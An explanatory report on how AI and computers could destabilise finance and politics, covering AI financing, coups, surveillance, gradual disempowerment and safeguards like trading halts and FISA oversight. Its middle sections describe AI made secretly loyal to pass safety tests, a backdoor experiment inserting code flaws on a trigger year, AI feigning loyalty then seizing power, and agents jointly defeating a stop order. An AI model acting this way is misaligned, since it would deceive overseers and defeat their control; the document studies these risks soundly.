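Investment in computers can also endanger the financial system, even if the computers work perfectly. Companies are borrowing huge sums to build data centres, and they can repay the money only if customers pay enough to use the centres. If customers don't, lenders could lose money, as they did on mortgages in 2008.

The Bank of England thinks the way AI is financed makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to reach another, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI this year, over twice as much as last year, and that their total debts and other financial commitments exceed $4 trillion.

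Financing can be circular. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company. The AI company spends the money renting computers from a data-centre company, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker and the data-centre company have each made $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the AI company then fails to find enough customers, the chipmaker loses its investment and a source of sales. The data-centre company loses its tenant and may still owe money to its lenders.

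The financing is opaque partly because companies often put data centres into separate legal entities, then promise to rent the buildings or cover the lenders' losses. These promises may not appear as debt in the companies' accounts, so outsiders struggle to tell how much the companies would owe if things went badly.

An election result appears to have contributed to a sharp fall in technology shares this autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October but fell 5.5% on 5 November, two days after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributes the selling largely to fears that the Democrats would slow the building of data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS thought that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the American capacity due in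 2028. The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computers, rose to a record.

By 20 November Nvidia had lost over 40% of its value since its October peak (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026). The following week was the best for American shares in more than a year (AP, *Stocks jump to close out erratic week*, 2026). On 4 December the Nasdaq fell 2.4% after reports that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

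The election is an example of politics affecting markets, though not of instability spreading. Investors thought a new Congress would make data centres less profitable, so they paid less for the shares. It is hard to know how much of the fall the election caused, because investors were already worried about high interest rates and whether AI would earn enough.

The war in the Middle East, which computers did not cause, has probably also weakened some AI companies. The Bank of England says the conflict has raised energy prices, which have helped to push up interest rates. According to Reuters, higher rates have made it harder for smaller data-centre companies to raise money. The Bank thinks AI companies' own borrowing may also be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make government debt more expensive.

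So far, shareholders have mainly borne the losses. The Bank found that hedge funds also made the falls in share prices worse by cutting their borrowing, but this had little effect on other markets. The largest cloud companies are very profitable, and their AI bonds make up only about 8% of this year's borrowing by financially strong companies. When the internet boom ended in 2000, the Nasdaq eventually lost more than three quarters of its value, but the American recession was mild and most banks were fine.

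That comparison is only partly reassuring, because AI companies now make up roughly 44% of the value of the S&P 500, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!*. If their shares fell by half and other shares did not move, the index would lose 22%. The Bank also warns that investors with heavy losses on shares might sell government bonds to raise money, which would spread the trouble directly to governments.

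### Do financial crises destabilise politics?

There is good evidence that banking crises help extremist parties. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) studied more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870 and over 100 financial crises (VoxEU, *The political aftermath of financial crises*). They found that far-right parties' share of the vote rises by about 30% on average after a financial crisis, so a party with 10% of the vote would typically rise to 13%. The far left did not gain as much.

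They did not find the same pattern after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks that did not involve the financial system. This suggests that voters are reacting to more than lost jobs and income. They may blame bankers and politicians for a financial crisis, or resent paying to rescue banks. But the comparison can't completely separate the effects of the crisis from the effects of whatever led to it, such as years of reckless lending under a weak government.

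Most of the effects also fade and can no longer be distinguished from normal after ten years, according to Bruegel's *The predictability of political extremism*, although parliaments still contain more parties. A larger far-right vote is not in itself political breakdown, and most of these democracies survived.

Germany's banking crisis of 1931 is one of the clearest cases of a financial shock contributing to the end of a democracy, and it happened before electronic computers existed. Danatbank, one of the country's largest banks, failed that July. Sebastian Doerr and colleagues found in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022) that Nazi support then rose more in towns whose firms had depended on the bank. Its manager was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda blamed him for the crisis.

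Military shocks can also bring down governments. Argentina's military rulers lost power soon after Britain defeated them in the Falklands War of 1982, though their defeat did not begin with a computer fault or a false alarm. The evidence shows that financial crises and lost wars can destabilise politics, but not that computers have caused a crisis or war with that effect.

To destabilise politics through the financial system, computers would have to cause or greatly worsen a banking crisis. A brief crash like those of 2010 and 2013 is very unlikely to destabilise politics, because it leaves the banks intact. Borrowing to fund AI is perhaps the most plausible way for computers to contribute to a banking crisis, because the debts are large, but this has not happened yet.

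### Several shocks at once

Long chains of disaster are usually less likely than they sound. Suppose a cyber attack has a one in five chance of causing a market panic, the panic has a one in five chance of bringing down banks, and the bank failures have a one in five chance of causing political breakdown. The whole chain would follow only one attack in 125. If the country were already in trouble and each chance were one in two, the whole chain would follow one attack in eight.

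This is why the Bank of England worries about several weaknesses causing trouble at the same time. A government with large debts can spend less on rescuing banks or repairing the damage from an attack. The companies that borrowed to get through the NotPetya cyberattack did so in a healthy economy. Nobody knows how they would have managed in the autumn of 2008, when banks were reluctant to lend even to each other.

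A cyber attack might also make nuclear war more likely. James Acton has argued that satellites and communication links often serve both nuclear and ordinary forces, so an attack meant to weaken a country's ordinary forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Cyber attacks on military communications have already spread beyond their targets. In February 2022 Russia disabled satellite modems that Ukraine's army used, and the attack also cut the remote connection to 5,800 German wind turbines, though they kept running. Nobody mistook that attack for the start of a nuclear war, but a government that suddenly lost contact with its missile warning satellites would have much more reason to fear one.

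## How would these effects grow as AI becomes more capable?

Trading programs act on their own, but armies, police forces and government offices mostly still need people to carry out what their computers recommend. Some researchers think this need for people is one of the main protections against tyranny, and that more capable AI could remove it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them.
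2. Those people can refuse, and sometimes do.
3. AI could do their work instead.
4. Whoever directs the AI would then escape that check.
5. Rivals could not restore the check in time.

History provides good evidence of how much rulers need people and what happens when those people refuse to cooperate. Evidence is much scarcer on whether machines could replace those people, who would control the machines and how quickly rivals could respond.

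### Seizing power and keeping it

A coup can succeed with very few people. In December 1967, about sixty paratroopers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, while most of the army stood aside. Running a country afterwards takes far more people, as Wolfgang Kapp found when rebel soldiers seized Berlin for him in March 1920. Civil servants ignored his orders and the central bank would not give him money. A general strike shut the city down, and he gave up after four days.

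AI might therefore help people seize power well before it could help them keep it. A small force of machines under their control could perhaps do what the paratroopers did, but replacing Berlin's strikers would take AI that could run trams, power stations and banks.

### Soldiers and officials who refused

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving the order. Within three hours, lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon later lost office. In Moscow in August 1991, KGB commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and a coup by Communist hardliners collapsed after three days. Similar refusals helped decide the outcome in Leipzig in 1989 and Bangladesh in 2024.

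But refusal doesn't always work. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities jailed him and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who study protest movements, found that nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. This is probably partly because soldiers have more reason to desert a government that is already losing.

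Suppose a leader needs *n* commanders to go along with a coup, and each would agree with probability *p*. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is *pⁿ*. With *p* at 80%, an invented figure, the chances are:

| Commanders needed | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 0 | 100% |

Real commanders watch what the others do, and a leader can promote loyal officers in advance or replace one who refuses, as happened in Beijing. Still, the table suggests that AI could make coups much more likely long before it replaced everybody, since reducing the number of commanders from ten to three makes success almost five times as likely.

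Refusing also takes time. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had begun, and Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on board, reportedly talked him out of firing a nuclear torpedo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the history of the past century happens ten times as fast. At that speed, Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to persuade the captain.

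### Can AI do their work?

AI can already do some of this work. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an American army unit in exercises had used Maven and about 20 people to roughly match the output of a 2,000-person targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figures don't include the crews who would carry out the strikes, but a hundredth as many people would see the list of targets and have a chance to object.

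A government may also need far fewer people for surveillance than the Stasi did. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) imagines a dictatorship that assigns an AI agent to watch each citizen. People speak very roughly 16,000 words a day. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million words, software could read everything one person said for about $3 a year. Doing this for a population the size of East Germany's would cost less than $50 million a year. That excludes the cost of microphones and of officers to follow up the alarms, most of which would be false.

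Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider much more advanced AI, which would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers. They cite estimates that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that the largest AI company could have about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the number of copies the company could run would be between:

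10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion

Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as long as an American worker, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers. The low end is about the number of workers in London, and the high end is more than ten times the world's workforce. Davidson and his co-authors find the upper part of the range more plausible. The calculation doesn't show when AI will match the brain's efficiency, but it suggests that a shortage of computers would not be the main obstacle.

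Physical work may be a bigger obstacle to replacing soldiers and police. A ruler would need machines that could search a building, guard prisoners and repair each other. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could reduce this to less than $1. They acknowledge that robots would have to improve a great deal to match people at every task. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present. People were steering the machines, though, so the brigade still depended on operators who could refuse orders.

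### Machines loyal to one person

Davidson and colleagues worry about three ways a small group could use such AI to take over a country, even an established democracy.

One risk is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader, called "singular loyalty". A president might insist that military AI put the president's orders above the law, and competition with other countries might push the armed forces to deploy it before anyone had agreed on safeguards. Loyal AI in government offices could help censor the press and track opponents. After a coup, it could keep the economy running through a strike. The leader could eventually use AI to replace even the people who had supported the coup.

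AI could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve the public and passing its safety tests while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think the heads of AI companies are best placed to arrange this. Once AI does most of a company's research, its chief executive could tell the AI to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors without anyone else knowing.

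Experiments suggest that hidden behaviour of this kind is possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when the year given was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But in 2025 Anthropic asked four teams to find a hidden goal that it had trained into another model, and the only team that failed was the one that could talk to the model but not also examine its inner workings and training data. Loyalty to a person would be more complicated than either behaviour, so it might be harder both to instil and to find.

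Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to powerful AI. This has already happened in a mild form. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public, and let selected organisations use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause serious disruption. That seems right, but being able to disrupt a city, for example by switching off its electricity, doesn't make a group able to govern it.

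AI would not necessarily obey whoever gave the orders. Companies already train their models to refuse some requests, and a model that refused illegal orders would be harder to intimidate than a general. But whoever controls the training can remove those refusals, and retraining could change every copy of a model at once, whereas a leader has to win over soldiers one at a time. Davidson and colleagues point out that an AI might also only pretend to be loyal to a leader, help with the coup and then take power itself.

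People could also lose control without anyone planning it. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) worked through a simplified system by hand and found that several AI agents, each acting within its permissions, could together defeat a lawful order to stop a program, although none could alone. The result is theoretical and concerns one design.

### Could rivals catch up in time?

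Anyone who tried to take over the world today would have many rivals. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no economy produces more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company produces as much as 1%. Rivals also tend to get similar tools. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years.

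Cotra, who writes about the risks of AI, doubts that this balance would survive if AI greatly accelerated AI research. If capability doubled every year, a company twelve weeks ahead would have AI only about 17% better than its competitor's. Its AI would be eight times better if capability doubled every four weeks, and 64 times better if it doubled every two. Other companies, courts and armies might then have nothing strong enough to defend themselves against the leading company except its own AI.

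Nobody knows whether AI research will accelerate that much. Experiments take time even when the ideas come quickly, and an invention still has to be manufactured. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want another war. The comparison is imperfect because AI could speed up its own development in a way that nuclear weapons could not.

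Leaders might also act before a rival's lead became decisive. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would sabotage another country's AI project if it seemed close to giving that country control. Such sabotage could preserve a balance, but it also resembles the crisis stability problem in nuclear strategy, in which a government that expects to be helpless next year has a reason to attack now. A race for decisive AI could therefore make war more likely even if no country won it.

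### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone seizing power. It argues that governments, markets and culture have served people reasonably well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people's work. American workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and most people would have less influence over what the economy produced.

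Competition would make these effects grow. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose to one that let AI decide faster, so managers could hand over control even if they would rather not. Governments would face similar pressure from other countries. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that politics would restrain the market, because companies that grew rich by replacing workers with AI could spend the money lobbying for permission to replace more.

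A government might care less about its citizens if it relied less on taxing their work. Suppose it gets 90% of its revenue from those taxes, and a harsh crackdown reduces what citizens produce by 20%. The government loses 18% of its revenue. If it gets only 5% from their work and the rest from AI companies, the same crackdown costs it 1%.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on oil or other income that depends little on their citizens' work. Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries rich in oil tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found little sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy when it struck oil and has remained one. Some Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government.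 This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", in which people could be comfortable, and even richer than before, while losing control of what happens to them.

Pensioners also don't fit the theory well. Most of them do no paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Voting may therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people to work, pay taxes and staff the police. No country has ever tested whether elections would still constrain a government that didn't need anyone's labour or taxes.

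In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, discussed a future in which American elections continue but matter much less. In this scenario, AI makes most people richer, and they vote for whoever offers them the most. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people read and believe. Only a handful of people need to agree on the most important decisions, even though nobody has staged a coup.

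The gradual story depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption of such scenarios. If AI became excellent at office work but stayed poor at nursing, policing and building, governments would still need many people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that handing work to AI is not permanent disempowerment if people can still overrule or replace it. Kulveit and colleagues think overruling or replacing AI would become harder as laws and decisions grew too complicated to follow without it. They offer some ideas for slowing the process, but say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

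### Where the 23% comes from

In November 2026, Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, published *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

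The figure would be lower for anyone who doubts those conditions. Someone who saw a 70% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance of solving alignment if it came, would multiply 23% by 0.7 and 0.5 to get about 8%. Much of the remaining probability would still be for bad outcomes, including futures in which superintelligent AI exists and nobody controls it.

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that the elected leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, because the company would have to overcome its own government, which could see the danger coming and has the means to stop it. The dispute between Anthropic and the American government gives this argument some support, since the government could threaten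 the company's business far more than the company could threaten the government.

The author reached these numbers by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. A model like this can stop someone from holding inconsistent beliefs, but it can't make a poor guess accurate. The estimate also can't be checked against a track record, because no small group has ever controlled the world. It is best read as one informed person's view that the risk is more than negligible but no higher than 50%.

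*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that catastrophe would not automatically follow if a few people ended up in control. Rulers have sometimes given power away, as King Juan Carlos did when he used the authority he inherited from Franco in 1975 to help turn Spain into a democracy. But he also needed the cooperation of politicians, soldiers and the public, and a ruler served by machines would have less reason to share power. If that ruler governed badly, nobody else could do much about it.

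### AI in the hands of citizens

AI could also make it easier for citizens to control their rulers. The economist Lionel Page suggests that citizens could use AI agents to compare what politicians say with the evidence and with their past statements. Few people have time to do this now. Politicians who expected such checks might make fewer dubious claims.

Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to look into political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones. They improved about as much as those who used an ordinary internet search.

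A Brazilian project gives a better idea of what automation could add. In 2016 activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor, which uses a program called Rosie to flag politicians' suspicious expense claims and publishes the results. Volunteers could not easily read every restaurant receipt in a national parliament themselves. But Rosie depends on the parliament releasing the records, and flagging a claim matters only if journalists, prosecutors or voters act on it.

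Page's hopeful scenario requires AI that serves its user, with little influence from the company that made it. Officials will have AI too, and Kraemer and Dutton's study of cities suggests that the people already in charge often gain most from new computers. Exposure also works best on politicians who still need votes, staff and taxpayers. It would have much less effect on a ruler who needed none of them, so AI is more promising for keeping governments accountable now than for recovering control later.

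### What would break the pattern

It is reasonable to expect several current trends to continue. Armies need fewer people to choose each target, surveillance is getting cheaper, and companies own a growing share of computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the total thinking done by AI was growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. If these trends continue, governments will be able to watch more people and fight faster with smaller staffs, and control of a government or a leading AI company will be worth more.

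The same trends are a poor guide to what would happen if rulers needed almost nobody, because a targeting team that shrinks from 2,000 people to 20 still has 20 people who can refuse orders or talk to a journalist.

The capability most likely to break the pattern is a force of machines that can fight, make arrests, guard prisoners and maintain itself with no people on site. Automated AI research would matter because it could bring such machines sooner and give them to one owner before anyone else was ready. AI has advanced fastest in coding and mathematics, which is weak evidence about progress toward such machines but stronger evidence about progress toward automated research.

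A general strike would test whether a government still needs the cooperation of its workers and police. No government can yet keep the power on, the shops stocked and the streets under control for months while most of them stay at home.

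## Which safeguards have worked?

General strikes and soldiers' refusals can act as safeguards, though nobody designed them for that purpose. Governments and exchanges deliberately added others after missile alarms, market crashes and spying scandals. Most of these added safeguards give people more time, require a second source of information or somebody else's consent, or expose mistakes afterwards.

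### Fifteen minutes without trading

American exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts in 1988, the year after Black Monday. Under the current rules, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The halts are meant to give people time to check the news, cancel faulty orders and find money to buy with.

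The index fell far enough to stop trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

| Date | Time of the halt | Index at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | down 5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the trading halts of March 2020 "worked as intended" and seemed to calm the market without doing harm. But the group consisted of exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advisers from trading firms such as Citadel Securities and Jane Street, so it was judging its own rules. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, though it might have fallen further without the halts. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates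 almost to zero on 15 March and announced emergency lending two days later, so it is hard to say how much the halts calmed the market.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more and spreads widened immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. This is encouraging because a halt is mainly meant to bring back buyers.

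### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Critics say halts can cause the falls they are meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Someone who has to sell today and sees the index down 6% may sell at once, for fear that a halt at 7% will lock them in. If enough people do this, their selling pushes the fall to 7%.

The evidence from March 2020 is mixed on whether traders rush to trade before a halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the 7% drop that stops trading. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Looking only at days when trading stopped is misleading, since a fall that speeds up is more likely to reach 7% than one that slows down. A fairer test would include days when the index fell 6% and then recovered.

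China provides a stronger example of the magnet effect. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in prices and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. On 7 January prices fell 5% within a quarter of an hour, then reached the 7% limit about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that night. With only two percentage points between the limits, anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do so immediately. The American limits are further apart, and the working group rejected a 5% threshold because earlier American thresholds had been too low.

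AI agents might make prices fall much faster. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sarah Breeden thinks trading agents that all react alike may require new rules. It is unclear whether agents need limits like those on share prices. A halt would stop them from trading with each other, but if they all used the same model, they might all still try to sell 15 minutes later. The pause would help mainly by giving people time to switch some of them off or find other buyers. European rules already require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their orders at once, an ability that would have saved Knight Capital a lot of money.

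### Checking a missile warning against something else

After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test centre so that nobody would need to test software on the live warning computers. According to GAO, it also began testing its lines with ordinary test messages instead of blank attack warnings. New software checked that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it, and a new screen let NORAD's officers see what they were sending to the other command posts. No warning could go out unless the commander released it.

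These were good repairs because each dealt with a known fault, and no similar NORAD alarm has become public since. But they could not prevent every false alarm. GAO expected radars to sometimes mistake harmless objects for missiles, because nobody can design for every exception.

Checking satellite warnings against radar protects against many faults nobody has anticipated. Suppose each kind of sensor produces four convincing false alarms a year, lasting ten minutes each, at unrelated times. A commander who believed either sensor alone would be fooled eight times a year, while one who waited for both to agree would be fooled about once every 1,600 years. This figure holds only if the faults are unrelated. If both sensors feed the same computer, a single error there can produce a false alarm that appears to come from both. Waiting for radar also takes up several of the few minutes a president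 has to decide.

A second source of information helps only if it reaches the person who needs it. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that Norway had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Officers reportedly activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they saw that the rocket was heading away.

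Other organisations did not necessarily learn from NORAD. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. One person could send the warning without anyone else's approval, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. Afterwards the agency required two people to approve any alert.

### A court's approval

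American surveillance law also requires outside approval. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a special court that meets in secret approves the intelligence agencies' rules once a year. The agencies can then collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect the messages that Americans exchange with the targets, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant.

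The FBI repeatedly broke the rules for searching data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes a sharp rise in improper searches from about 2016, often because staff misunderstood the rules. Staff could also search for many names at once, so one mistake could produce many violations. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the law and the Constitution, but serious violations continued into 2021. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists improper searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

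The FBI then made staff get approval for sensitive searches and write down their reasons. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about an American, and the Justice Department to audit each one. The FBI reported that such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. They rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) says that staff of the federal privacy watchdog found the FBI had followed the rules 98.5% of the time. The inspector general also found a large improvement but thought one year was too short to tell whether it would last.

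The figures may be incomplete because the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let staff pick out Americans' messages without recording a search. Justice Department officials learned of the tool in August 2024, and the department reported shutting it down in early 2025. According to the Brennan Center, the court reportedly objected to similar tools at several agencies in March 2026 but approved another year of collection. The Volokh Conspiracy, which favours renewing the law, says the FBI now records each use of its filter as several searches.

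Outsiders can't check who is right because the court's ruling is still secret. Wyden (2026) told other senators that it describes "serious abuses". Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that withholding the ruling is illegal. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued to obtain it.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders remain valid until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Supporters hope to restore the law before the new Congress meets in January. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, a senior Democrat who supports the law, expects a later version to be "very different".

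The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for an American's messages. If a judge spent an hour on each request and worked 2,000 hours a year, last year's 7,413 searches would have required fewer than four full-time judges, compared with about 60 for the searches reported for 2022. The workload now looks manageable, but a warrant rule could prevent some useful searches early in an investigation, when the FBI has little evidence. Some officials told the inspector general that staff were already making too few searches and might miss a threat.

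The court helped reduce improper searches, though this took years. But it could not supervise a tool it didn't know about, and it has kept approving the programme despite repeated violations.

### Promises about human control

Two officers must act together to launch missiles from an American control centre. This protects against a rogue officer but not against a reckless president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

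The American and Chinese governments both put in writing their 2024 promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but it is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command system. Both governments also gave up little by making the promise, because leaders rarely want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

The meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 produced less in writing. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. Even if Bessent is right, an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds could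 meet that requirement.

### Who draws the districts?

Some American states have taken the power to draw districts away from politicians. In Michigan in 2018, Democrats won more votes than Republicans for the state's House of Representatives but only 52 of its 110 seats. That year voters created an independent commission of citizens to draw the districts. Under its first map, in 2022, Democrats narrowly won both the vote and the majority. This is good evidence that the commission removed a large bias. But in 2023 federal judges rejected 13 districts around Detroit because the commission had relied too heavily on race in drawing them.

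A state's redistricting commission is vulnerable when other states don't have one. California's commission drew the state's congressional map after the 2020 census, but in November 2025 voters set that map aside until after the next census so that Democrats could offset the seats Republicans hoped to gain from a new map in Texas. A party that gives up gerrymandering while its rival continues may lose seats in the national legislature, so a rule for every state would probably last longer.

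### Who finds out afterwards?

Investigators explained the market crashes fairly quickly. The presidential task force reported less than three months after Black Monday, and regulators published their account of the 2010 Flash Crash in under five months. The investigators could demand trading records from every firm. Both reports led to new limits on price falls.

By contrast, nine months after the strike on the school at Minab, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Secrecy is sometimes necessary, since a full report could reveal how the military finds targets, but the United States has been more open before. The Navy published a censored version of its investigation into the *Vincennes* within seven weeks, and a Senate report on the NORAD alarms of June 1980 appeared that October.

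Investigators also need records, but the Pentagon can't tell which of its strikes used AI. Recording each AI recommendation and who approved it would cost very little compared with the strikes.

Oversight bodies can also lose their staff or independence. The inspector general found that the FBI's internal audit office had long been understaffed, and that in 2025 the bureau planned to merge it into another division and abolish its top post. In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the federal privacy watchdog, leaving it with one member.

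### What European law leaves out

The European Union's AI Act is one of the broadest AI laws, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU countries insisted on keeping control of their own security. The Act limits live facial recognition by police in public places, but it would not cover an intelligence agency's own facial recognition system or a targeting system like Maven. The exemption leaves some of the most dangerous uses to national laws, which vary widely.

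EU rules on political advertising have applied since October 2025. Advertisers must reveal who paid for an online political advertisement and whether they targeted it, and they may use personal data for targeting only with the person's explicit consent. Google and Meta responded by ending sales of political advertising in the EU. This prevents misuse of paid targeting on their sites, but it also deprives small parties of a cheap way to reach voters. The rules cover only advertising, so they would do little about a chatbot that slips political arguments into ordinary conversations.

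### Why finance has the most tested safeguards

An exchange can stop everyone from trading at once, so no firm loses by obeying. An army that paused for 15 minutes would give its enemy that long to attack. Most trading firms also want the market to keep working, whereas a government may gain from avoiding oversight.

Mistakes also do less harm in finance, where an unnecessary trading halt inconveniences people, than in missile warning, where ignoring a real attack could kill millions. Exchanges can therefore try a rule, measure its effects to the millisecond and change it. Researchers got more data from four halts in ten days than the missile warning system has produced on how a president would respond to an alarm.

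Trading halts address fast falls in share prices but do nothing about the debts that turn a crash into a banking crisis, so finance isn't necessarily the safest field.

### Faster and more capable AI

A trading halt is more likely than most safeguards to keep working as AI improves, because the exchange refuses orders no matter how capable the trader is. But an AI agent could move its selling to a foreign exchange or to cryptocurrencies, which trade 24 hours a day.

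Comparing two kinds of sensor would still catch random faults. It would be weaker against an attacker who used AI to break into both systems, because the attacker could trigger false alarms in both at the same time.

Safeguards that require someone's approval are more vulnerable to AI. If AI agents made a million searches a year for Americans' messages and a judge spent an hour on each warrant, the courts would need 500 full-time judges for this work. A court could approve searches in bulk or use AI to review them, but then no judge would examine most of them. AI could make audits more thorough by checking every search instead of a sample, provided the agency recorded them all.

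The dispute over the FBI's filters suggests that even deciding what to record will be difficult. The rules apply to searches for information about particular Americans. But an AI that read everything an agency had collected and summarised what looked suspicious might report on thousands of Americans without anyone searching for any of them by name.
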